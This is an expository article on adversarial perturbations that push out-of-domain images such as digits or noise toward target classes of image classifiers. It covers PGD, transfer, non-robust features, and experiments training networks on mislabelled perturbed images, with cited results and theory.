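# Adversarial perturbations that push out-of-domain images toward a target distribution: attacks, data augmentation and limits

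## What it means to push an image toward another distribution

An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to an input that alters a machine-learning model's output. Most research starts with an image that the model classifies correctly and changes it until the model outputs a different label. But the starting image can also come from outside the data the model was built for, such as random noise, a drawing or a photograph of something unrelated. This means people can use the technique if they have access to a model but none of the images it was meant to handle. Attackers have used such images to get past filters, copy models and reconstruct private training data, while researchers have used them as extra training data. In each case it matters whether the perturbed image has moved toward the target distribution, meaning the class or domain it is intended to resemble, or only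 into the region that one model assigns to that class.

### Classifiers and images from outside their domain

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has ten of them: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Its images measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier for CIFAR-10 takes in 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. From these it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the ten logits z₁ to z₁₀ into probabilities:

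pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The ten probabilities add up to 1 for any input, so the model cannot output "none of these".

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss on labelled images. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The images come from a training distribution, an idealised source that produces small photographs of ten kinds of object. An out-of-domain image comes from some other source. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) distinguish two cases in *Out-of-Distribution Data*. In a semantic shift, the image belongs to a class absent from the training data, such as a handwritten 7 given to the ten-object classifier. A covariate shift keeps the class but changes the appearance,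 as in a pencil sketch of a truck.

A handwritten digit is a good test because none of the classifier's possible answers is correct. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested handwritten digits on a network that classifies 95.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. On unmodified digits, the network's average probability was 0.62 for the most favoured of the ten classes and about zero for the least favoured. An attacker who submits unmodified digits therefore gets moderate confidence and cannot choose the label. After a small perturbation targeting any one of the ten classes, the average confidence in that class was at least 0.99.

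A perturbed digit does not fit the definition of an adversarial example in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025). The definition compares the trained classifier with a "ground-truth" classifier, which represents human judgement and has an extra label for nonrelevant input. The starting image must have a real class, and the trained classifier must label it correctly. A digit is nonrelevant to a classifier of animals and vehicles, so it does not meet the first requirement. Sehwag and colleagues require only that the seed image (the unmodified starting image) come from another distribution and that the model assign the perturbed version to the chosen class.

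### The targeted objective

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues defined the targeted problem as finding the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier output a chosen label, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Because this is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the model's loss for the chosen label, varying the weighting until the classifier's output changed. Carlini and Wagner used the same trade-off in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) to build attacks for three measures of the change's size.

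Much later work fixes the size in advance and minimises only the loss:

minimise L(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Here x is the seed image, δ the perturbation, t the target class, L the loss and ε the perturbation budget. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values move by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 norm is the number of values that change. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, but an L2 budget of 1.74 would also allow three values to jump from 0 to 1 while the rest stay the same, which the L∞ budget of 8/255 would not.

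When the seed is a correctly classified photograph, the perturbation budget is meant to keep people from noticing the change. Sehwag and colleagues give two reasons for a budget when the seed is out-of-domain. The attacker may need to preserve what the seed shows, for instance so that a moderation filter flags a picture that still looks innocuous. Setting a budget also helps measure how close to an arbitrary point one can find inputs that the model places in the target class. If the seed is pure noise, there is no content to preserve, and the attacker can relax the limit.

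### Projected gradient descent

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argued that projected gradient descent (PGD) is the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. PGD adjusts an image's pixels while holding the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training. Andrej Karpathy explained fooling methods in general this way in a 2015 blog post, *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*.

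1. Start from the seed image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the network, compute the loss for the target class, and work backwards through the layers to get the gradient, which tells how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value rose slightly.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in whichever direction lowers the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. For an L∞ budget this means clipping any value that has strayed more than ε from the seed, or that has left the range from 0 to 1.
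5. Return to step 2, and stop when the loss no longer falls.

Each round replaces the current image x′ with Π[x′ − α · sign(∇L(x′, t))], where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels and Π is the projection. Sehwag and colleagues allowed between 100 and 1,000 rounds and found that 100 was usually enough. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the one-round version, called the fast gradient sign method, which uses a step of size ε.

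All of this requires white-box access, where the attacker knows the model's weights. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. They can estimate the gradient by repeatedly changing the image slightly, querying the model and recording how the confidence changes. Sehwag and colleagues needed about 3,000 queries per image on average to do this against a commercial content-moderation model. Alternatively, the attacker can run PGD on a surrogate model of their own and submit the resulting image to the victim model.

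Computing a perturbation on a surrogate model helps only if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also works on a model that wasn't used to compute it. Transfer is common but partial, and it can be stronger in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with one also trained on adversarial examples. The ordinary classifier misclassified 89.4% of digits perturbed using an ordinary classifier. Perturbations computed on the ordinary classifier caused an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, while those computed on the adversarially trained classifier caused an error rate of 40.9% on the ordinary one.

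### Why small changes add up: a linear example

Suppose a linear classifier separates "truck" from "not truck" by multiplying each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, then adding up the products and a constant. The sum is the logit, and the confidence in "truck" is 1 / (1 + exp(−logit)). A handwritten digit with a logit of −1 gets 27% confidence in "truck".

The gradient of the logit with respect to a pixel value is simply that pixel's weight. The best perturbation under an L∞ budget of 8/255 therefore raises every value with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount. No contribution cancels another:

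3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93

The logit goes from −1 to about +0.93 and the confidence from 27% to 72%, though no pixel value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. (The sum assumes that every value has room to move. A digit on a pure black background has many values at 0 that can only rise, so it would shift by less.)

If the same changes have random signs, their average effect on the logit is zero, with a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.035. A typical random perturbation therefore moves the confidence by less than one percentage point. The aligned perturbation's effect is about 55 standard deviations from the mean, so nobody would find it by adding random noise.

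Goodfellow and colleagues show that for n inputs with weights of average magnitude m, the aligned shift is εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. In their experiments, random noise was a poor substitute for aligned perturbations in training. A network trained on digits with random shifts of ±ε at every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of fast-gradient-sign examples, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples.

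They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. The evidence supports that claim less well. Many networks are linear within small regions of the input space and bend at the borders between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in different regions, and that networks bend more along the fast-gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The linear example explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one, but not why a particular deep network is easy to fool. Because the gradient changes as the image moves, PGD recomputes it at every step.

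### Three meanings of "closer to the target"

An *output match* means that the model assigns high confidence to the target class, which is all the targeted objective requires. A *feature match* means that the network's internal activations for the perturbed image are close to its activations for a real target image. *Realism* means that the image would pass as a real sample of the target distribution, both to people and to unrelated models.

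An attack posed as an optimisation problem can include further criteria, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. To match features, the attacker replaces the class loss with the distance ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x*)‖, where φ gives the activations at a chosen layer and x* is a target image. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour et al., 2016) describes images that people would take for one picture, but whose internal representation closely resembles that of a very different picture from another class. Matching features therefore does not make an image realistic either. It does seem to transfer better between models. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, 2019) reports beating competition-winning attacks by more than 30% on targeted measures. However, the attacker needs at least one target image, or its activations,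 while matching an output requires only a target class.

An output match does not imply realism. In the linear example, the logit depends on the image's position along a single direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The perturbation moves the digit along that direction and leaves its position along the other 3,071 unchanged, so the image still looks like a digit. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. The optimal perturbation at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%, yet a person would not recognise the perturbation as related to 3s or 7s.

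A more accurate classifier would not fix this, because training constrains a model only where there are data. Petersen and Zech construct an example in which the classifier makes no errors on real data. Every real data point lies on one line through the input space, with one class on each side of the origin. If the classifier's weight vector is tilted partly away from that line, the classifier still labels every real point correctly, but its output also depends on movement at right angles to the line, where real data do not vary. A perturbation in that direction can flip the label without changing the true class. Deep networks are similarly underconstrained. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts that Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. PGD follows those gradients, so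 two equally accurate models could push the same digit in unrelated directions.

Even against a single model, very different perturbations can work about equally well. When Mądry and colleagues restarted untargeted PGD from many random points around the same image, the runs reached almost the same loss, but their endpoints were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, at angles close to 90 degrees. If so many different perturbations work equally well, the label they produce is weak evidence of what is in the image.

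Raising the score of a target class on a standard network generally yields a grainy version of the original image, as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) note in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* The result looks more like the target class if the network was adversarially trained. This training minimises the loss on the worst perturbation within a budget, which makes the network less sensitive to small changes. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran targeted PGD on such networks, which added stripes to horses and turned hand-drawn sketches into plausible animals. Kaur and colleagues found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over noisy copies of the input.

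Robustness does not guarantee that a model's gradients will move an image toward the target distribution. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared the gradients of CIFAR-10 models with estimates of the data's score, which is the direction in which images become more probable under the real distribution. Following the score is about the most literal way to move an image toward a distribution. The match improved with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined, so excessively robust models also did poorly. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier only on horses and zebras, one version relied on cues too weak to give a meaningful translation between them.

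The image-generation results of Santurkar and colleagues show that images can score well with a classifier and still be far from realistic. On ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 classes, their images reached an Inception Score of 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading generator of the time. This score is higher when a separate network classifies the images confidently and the images cover many classes. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and where lower is better, they scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues offer a natural explanation: their images are in effect adversarial examples, which transfer between models, so another classifier will tend to assign them to the target class too. Success on an unrelated model is therefore weaker evidence of realism than it first appears. They also drew their seeds from a normal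 distribution fitted to real images of the target class, rather than starting from arbitrary images.

However, there is evidence that perturbations can have meaningful structure even when they look like noise on any one image. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021) optimised a single perturbation to push a whole distribution of images toward one class, and patterns emerged that people could recognise. Some of the remaining noise may be non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in real data but that a small perturbation can reverse. An image could then contain real information about the target class that models detect but people do not.

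### Four directions a perturbation can take

A perturbation *toward a chosen class* lowers the loss for that class, and the optimization usually continues after the predicted label has changed. Sehwag and colleagues used a loss from Carlini and Wagner that stops falling once the target logit exceeds every other logit by a margin κ, which the attacker sets.

A perturbation *toward a decision boundary* stops where two classes have equal scores. For a linear model, the shortest L2 distance to the boundary is |logit| / ‖w‖, where w is the vector of weights. In the worked example, this distance is about 0.90. Under the L∞ norm, a change of just over 4/255 per pixel value is enough, which is roughly half the budget. The resulting image has a confidence of 50%, so it is a poor example of a truck even as measured by the model, but it lies on the boundary.

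An untargeted perturbation pushes an image *away from the model's current answer*. It raises the loss for the current label, so the minus sign in the PGD formula becomes a plus, and the image ends up in whatever class is easiest to reach. In a model with two classes, this is the same as a push toward the other class, but with ten classes the two can move the image in different directions. An out-of-domain seed such as a digit has no correct label among the ten object classes, so the attack can only push it away from whatever label the model outputs. This is one reason Sehwag and colleagues used only targeted attacks.

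A perturbation *away from the training domain* makes an image look less familiar but need not change its class. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish perturbations that alter the class label from those that act on an out-of-domain detector, which scores inputs and rejects unfamiliar ones. The second kind can make the detector accept an out-of-domain image or reject an in-domain one. To compute it, an attacker follows the gradient of the detector's score instead of the classifier's loss. Moving an image away from the training domain also doesn't specify which distribution it should move toward. A photograph of a truck can stop registering as a CIFAR-10 image in countless ways, and few of them turn it into a sketch, a night scene or any other kind of picture that exists independently of the optimisation.

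## Classifiers trained only on mislabelled, perturbed images

Training a classifier on perturbed images can test whether the perturbations contain information about their target class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) perturbed each image in a training set toward some class t, relabelled it as t, and trained a new network only on these images. A frog perturbed toward "horse" still looks like a frog, so to a person nearly every label in this training set is wrong. Yet the new network recognised unmodified photographs of horses, and of the other classes, far more often than chance. The starting images were real images from the same dataset, so they were out-of-domain only with respect to the target class. Later experiments replaced them with random noise.

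### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues explain the result through non-robust features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

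E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

Suppose images have only two pixel values. Class +1 centres on (1, 0.1) and class −1 on (−1, −0.1), and within each class the values have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. After scaling, both values have a usefulness of about 0.71. If an adversary can move each value by 0.15, the usefulness of the first drops to 0.60 and that of the second to −0.35, so the second now points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both values because both lower the loss, but a person who sees only large differences would notice only the first.

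### The experiment

The procedure has five steps.

1. Train a standard classifier, the source model, on the ordinary training set with correct labels.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image x.
3. Run targeted PGD against the source model, starting from x and staying within a small L2 budget.
4. Store the perturbed image with the label t, and discard the true label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the stored images, then test it on unmodified images with their true labels.

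Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine kinds of animal. They ran 100 steps of PGD and limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. A perturbation of norm 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 2.3 on a 0–255 scale.

They chose t in two ways. In the random version, they drew t uniformly from all the classes, so the visible picture doesn't predict its label, though about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images keep their own label by chance. In the fixed version, t is always the next class in the list, so every dog is labelled "frog". The visible picture then predicts the training label perfectly but predicts the wrong label at test time. A network that learned only to recognise what people see would label every test dog a frog and score about zero.

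| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random t | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed t | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance is 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because dogs account for 118 of its 203 underlying ImageNet classes.

The fixed version is the harder test, and the network trained on it did partly learn the visible content. When Ilyas and colleagues scored its CIFAR-10 predictions against the shifted labels, so that "frog" counted as correct for a dog, its accuracy was 16.2%. Its predictions therefore followed what it had learned from the perturbations much more often than what it had learned from the visible content. The networks also scored 55% (random) and 44% (fixed) on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with a somewhat different distribution,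 so the result is unlikely to come from tuning to one set of test images.

### What the result implies

In the random version, the perturbation is almost the only link between a training image and its label. The test images contain no perturbations, so a network that does well on them must have learned patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

The 2019 result shows that the perturbations do more than exploit one model's mistakes in regions without data. At least part of them must point in a direction along which real classes differ, because a network trained on perturbations like those in Petersen and Zech's example, which move images only in directions where real data do not vary, would learn nothing about real images.

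Non-robust features would also explain transfer, where a perturbation made for one network fools another. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features should affect both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the fixed-target dataset they had built with a ResNet-50, a common image network. The architectures that learned most from this dataset were also the ones that perturbations from the ResNet-50 fooled most often.

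Some adversarial perturbations lack this signal. In a 2019 reply, Preetum Nakkiran designed perturbations not to transfer, and Ilyas and colleagues report that these could not be used to train a good classifier. Major-to-minor translation relies on the signal to turn perturbed images into training examples of rare classes, whereas training with uniform labels teaches a network to assign equal probability to every class when given a perturbed image.

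### Does the signal come from the data or from the source model?

A perturbation too small to turn a frog into a horse can still make every frog labelled "horse" very slightly more horse-like in ways that people could in principle see. In another reply from 2019, Gabriel Goh estimated that this leakage of visible information could provide a small amount of accuracy in the random version. Leakage cannot easily explain the accuracy in the fixed version, where the visible features of the seed strongly favour the wrong answer.

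A more basic objection is that the source model has already learned the classes from correctly labelled images. The perturbations depend on its weights, so the new network may be learning what the source model learned. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports an experiment that used a fixed mapping between CIFAR-10 classes and removed every cat image from the perturbed training set. The new network could still classify clean photographs of cats. It had learned to recognise them from images of another class that were perturbed toward "cat" using the source model's gradients.

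The same experiment shows that the network also learns from the seed image's visible content. The mapping assigned cats the label "frog" and frogs the label "truck", so removing the cats also removed every image labelled "frog". With no perturbations toward "frog" to learn from, the network failed to recognise clean frogs and tended to classify them as trucks, the label it had seen on pictures of frogs.

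A perturbation can influence a classifier's training more than the visible content of the image does, even when the label is correct. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* also reports training five architectures on perturbed CIFAR-10 images with their correct labels. The trained networks had between 6% and 11% accuracy on clean images, which is around or below chance.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such datasets merely encode the source model's weights. In a related experiment, they found the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the source. This rules out literal copying of weights, but a network with a different architecture could still pick up what the source model has learned. The signal is also information about real classes, because the source model was trained on those classes. Someone with access to the model but no target images can therefore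 obtain training data that contain information about the target class, but only what the model has learned and its gradients reveal.

### Why the source model's boundary matters

How much signal a perturbation contains also depends on how the source model was trained. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, relate this signal to the thickness of the decision boundary. To measure thickness, they draw a straight line between a training image and a version of it perturbed toward a random class. They measure the length of the part where the difference between the two classes' probabilities is between 0 and 0.75, and average this length over many pairs. A thin boundary means that the model's confidence changes abruptly.

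For a linear classifier with weight vector w, the thickness is ln 7 / ‖w‖, or about 1.95 / ‖w‖, if the line crosses the whole region. The truck classifier in the earlier example has ‖w‖ ≈ 1.11, which gives a thickness of about 1.76. Doubling every weight would halve the thickness without moving the boundary.

Yang and colleagues repeated the mislabelled-data experiment on CIFAR-10 with random targets and an L2 budget of 2.0, four times the earlier budget. They trained the source models in four ways: normally, with a small learning rate, without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. New networks learned less from datasets produced by source models with thicker boundaries. The source models' accuracy did not explain this pattern. The model trained without weight decay classified 91.8% of clean test images correctly,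 against 94.3% for the normally trained one, but its perturbations made the best training set.

The cause is uncertain. Yang and colleagues suggest that a thick boundary may be more complex, so that perturbations toward it are closer to random and less related to the data. Alternatively, a fixed perturbation budget may raise the target's probability less when the boundary is thick. Either way, two accurate models can add different amounts of usable signal to the same seed with the same target class.

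### A theory for shallow networks

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) derives conditions under which learning from mislabelled images must work. The analysis covers two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a network with one hidden layer and a leaky ReLU activation, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant γ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the hidden layer, uses infinitely small steps and continues indefinitely.

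The strongest assumption is that the training images are nearly orthogonal. The inner product ⟨x, z⟩ of two images x and z is the sum of the products of their corresponding pixel values, and orthogonal images have an inner product of zero. For N training images of equal length, the inner product of any two must be at most γ³/(3N) times their squared length.

Under these assumptions, an earlier result by Frei and colleagues (2023) shows that the network's decision depends only on the sign of a linear function:

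B(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩

Here z is the image to classify, xₙ and yₙ are the training images and their labels, and each λₙ is a positive weight. The gradient of B is the vector w = Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ. The best perturbation of xₙ toward a target label tₙ within an L2 budget of ε is therefore

ηₙ = ε tₙ w / ‖w‖

Each perturbation is a weighted sum of all the training images, with images from one class added and images from the other subtracted, although it may look like noise.

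Suppose that a new network of the same kind trains on the images xₙ + ηₙ with the labels tₙ. If these images are also nearly orthogonal, the same result applies to the new network, with new positive weights μₙ. Its decision depends on the sum of μₙ tₙ ⟨xₙ + ηₙ, z⟩. The label tₙ appears once in front of the inner product and once inside ηₙ, so in the part that comes from the perturbation it is squared and becomes 1. After division by the sum of the weights, the new boundary function is

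B′(z) = (Σ μₙ tₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩) / (Σ μₙ) + ε B(z) / ‖w‖

The left-hand term comes from the visible seeds and their wrong labels. The right-hand term is the original boundary function multiplied by a positive constant. If the labels are random, the seeds' contributions tend to cancel, while the perturbations all push in the same direction. Where the right-hand term is larger, the new network makes the same decision as the source model.

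Kumano and colleagues prove that with random labels the two networks agree with a probability of at least 99.99% as the number of images and dimensions grows, except on certain inputs. They also assume that the training images' contributions to B do not mostly cancel. The exceptions correlate strongly with a few training images without also correlating weakly with many others. A training image is one example, because the other images do not outweigh the direct effect of its own wrong label on the left-hand term. Test images rarely duplicate training images, which fits the good test accuracy in practice.

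The assumptions exclude realistic datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, far too many images for all of them to be nearly orthogonal in the required sense. The theory also limits the perturbation budget to the order of √(d/N), where d is the number of dimensions, whereas budgets in practice are on the order of √d.

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops the orthogonality requirement. Its results hold for any data distribution, perturbation budget and training time, and for ordinary one-step gradient perturbations, but the hidden layer must be wide enough that training barely changes which neurons respond to an input. With a linear loss, the width must exceed the order of d²(T + T′)², where d is the input dimension and T and T′ are the training times of the source network and the new network. For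 CIFAR-10, d² alone is about 9.4 million. The bound is probably loose, because a width of about 100 was enough in the paper's experiments with 100-dimensional artificial data.

The perturbation is again a blend of training images, but those similar to the seed count for more. Let Φ(a, b) measure how far two inputs activate the same randomly initialised neurons. The perturbation of xₙ is then parallel to

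(T/N) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ + ξₙ

where ξₙ is a remainder that becomes relatively less important with longer training and more dimensions. To compare the source model's decisions with those of the new network, Kumano and colleagues define an approximation of each:

F(z) = (1/N) Σₙ yₙ Φ(xₙ, z) ⟨xₙ, z⟩

G(z) = (1/N²) Σₙ Φ(xₙ + rₙ, z) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) ⟨xₖ, z⟩

Here rₙ is the perturbation of xₙ. The theorem for random labels has three conditions. F(z) must be far enough from zero, G(z) must be far enough from zero, and the two must have the same sign. If all three hold, the source model and the new network assign z to the same class with high probability. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the threshold for F is on the order of 1 + 1/T, and the threshold for G is on the order of

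1/T + (√d/ε) · (1/T′ + √(Σₙ(⟨xₙ, z⟩ + 1)²) / N)

A larger budget ε lowers the threshold for G but cannot remove the 1/T term. More dimensions help throughout, because F and G can grow in proportion to d. The networks may disagree on images near either approximate boundary, and on images that resemble the positive class when compared with about half of the training images and the negative class when compared with the other half.

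The theorem concerns agreement with the source model, which may itself be wrong. It also covers only features that a shallow network can use, which are combinations of raw pixels. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks are thought to use higher-level features, which attacks are thought to exploit. Results for simple models can also fail to hold for photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier for two Gaussian classes can reach perfect accuracy after training on data that an adversary has almost entirely mislabelled, but notes that this does not happen with CIFAR-10.

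### Starting from noise

When the seeds are real images, it is unclear whether the network learns from the perturbations or from the images themselves, since a picture of a frog labelled "horse" might have a horse in the background. Kumano and colleagues therefore extended their one-hidden-layer theory to seeds of uniform random noise. With enough dimensions and enough noise images, the new network agrees with the source model on any input with high probability, and the exception for images that resemble a few training examples no longer applies. The proof requires the number of dimensions to exceed the square of the number of noise images.

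In an experiment with artificial data, a new network trained on 10,000 perturbed noise images in 10,000 dimensions classified 99% of the source model's training examples correctly. With only 100 dimensions, accuracy was 63%. Training on unperturbed noise gave about 50%, which is chance. The source model's training examples were themselves random noise with random labels, so there were no real classes to learn. The perturbations had passed on labels that the source model had memorised. This is strong evidence that perturbations can transmit a model's decisions, but it also means that learning from them successfully does not by itself prove those decisions reflect real classes.

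Kumano and colleagues then tested real datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For real seeds, they used images from the same dataset and drew random targets only from the nine incorrect classes. These are their results with L2 perturbations, measured on clean test images:

| Dataset | Real seeds, random t | Real seeds, fixed t | Noise seeds, random t |
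|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

Across L0, L2 and L∞ perturbations, classifiers trained on perturbed noise reached between 26% and 33% accuracy on the two simpler datasets and about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance. Training on real CIFAR-10 images with only a few pixels perturbed toward random targets still gave 54.9%, so a network can learn from perturbations that cover only part of an image. The experiments did not test perturbed photographs from an unrelated domain, a case between noise and real CIFAR-10 images.

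Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise failed on CIFAR-10 because it is too unlike natural images, or because the classifier cannot extract features from it that apply to photographs. Noise was useful in a separate experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who optimised each noise image for 10,000 rounds to match a standard model's internal activations for a real CIFAR-10 image. A network trained on the results reached 45.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 87.7% when the optimisation started from other training images. However, they did not limit the perturbations to a small size, and each noise image needed a real target image to match. Comparing the two studies therefore does not show which of these differences made the noise useful.

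### Visible patterns can contain less signal

A perturbation that looks more like its target is not necessarily better training data. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei et al., 2021) compares ordinary perturbations, computed separately for each image, with universal ones, where a single pattern pushes many images toward the same class. Its experiments use ImageNet-M10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an L2 budget of 6.0.

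When magnified, the universal patterns contained shapes resembling birds, dog and cat heads, and outlines of cars and trucks. Park and colleagues cut out random patches and found that those that worked best as attacks were also easier for people to identify with the target class. Universal patterns also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image. Ordinary perturbations looked like noise, and shifting them by more than eight pixels reduced their success rate to the chance level of 10%.

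Image-specific perturbations were much better for training than universal ones. In the mislabelled-data experiment with random targets, networks trained with image-specific perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy on clean images, compared with 23.2% for networks trained with universal perturbations. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks.

Most of the drop in accuracy occurred well before the patterns became universal. Park and colleagues varied the number of images for which they optimised each pattern. Accuracy was 74.5% for one image, about 57% to 61% for two to eight, 34.3% for 16 and 21.8% for 32. The patterns' visual quality clearly improved only at about 64 images. Making the images more alike did not help much, as patterns computed for a single narrow category, such as one breed of dog, gave 27.1% accuracy.

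This is probably because a universal pattern is limited to features that work on every image, while separate perturbations can each use different features. A training set with thousands of separate perturbations therefore contains a wider sample of what the source model has learned about a class, even though no single perturbation looks like that class.

### Averaging reveals recognisable shapes

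People can sometimes recognise the content of ordinary perturbations after averaging removes the noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. For each photograph, they computed perturbations on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the image per network, and averaged the 2,700 results.

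Participants who saw the averaged perturbations without the photographs chose the correct class from a list of 20 in 80.7% of cases, where guessing would give 5%. A network that had not contributed to the average identified 56.0% of the averaged perturbations, compared with 5.5% of perturbations from a single model. The averaged perturbations were also stronger attacks. At the same size, they reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while single-model perturbations reduced it to 63.3%.

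However, the "correct" class in this test was the class of the original photograph. The attacks were untargeted, and the average typically showed the photographed object with its contrast reversed, so adding it to the photograph weakened the object's features. Menn and colleagues call this masking. They distinguish it from generation, where a perturbation adds features of another class, which they observed mainly in targeted attacks. The 80.7% figure is therefore evidence that perturbations remove recognisable features of the old class, but does not measure how well people can recognise a target class. The recognisable part caused most of the loss in accuracy. Perturbing only the area inside the object's outline reduced accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, while perturbing only the background left it between 60.6% and 69.0%.

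### Robust classifiers add content that people can see

The two-pixel example shows why adversarially trained classifiers need no averaging. A standard classifier for two Gaussian classes weights each value by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. Its gradient therefore points almost entirely along the small value, although the classes differ ten times more in the large one. Ilyas and colleagues show that adversarial training in this model acts much like raising the variances, especially the small ones. At one strength of training (λ = 4 in their formula), the weights become about 0.69 and 0.33. A perturbation computed from this classifier mainly changes the large value, the difference a person would notice.

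A robust classifier resists small perturbations, so it makes a poor source model for the mislabelled-data experiment. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust source model with the same perturbation budget on CIFAR-10, the new network's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 25.2% with random targets and from 43.7% to 5.8% with fixed targets. With fixed targets, the new network gave the shifted label for 65.5% of test images. It had learned to label dogs as frogs, for example, because the perturbations contained too little frog signal to outweigh the visible dogs.

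With larger budgets, perturbations computed using a robust classifier add visible class features to the seed image, as Santurkar and colleagues showed with horses and sketches. Kumano and colleagues also cite *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) as work on robust models whose gradients match human perception.

The difference is clearest when the starting images are noise. When Ilyas and colleagues altered noise to match a robust model's activations for a real CIFAR-10 image, the result resembled that image. Matching a standard model's activations produced no such resemblance. A network trained on the robust model's images classified 84.1% of clean test images correctly, and 29.4% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.5. A network trained on the standard model's images classified 45.6% of clean test images correctly, and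 none under attack.

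## Attacks that make out-of-domain images look familiar to a classifier

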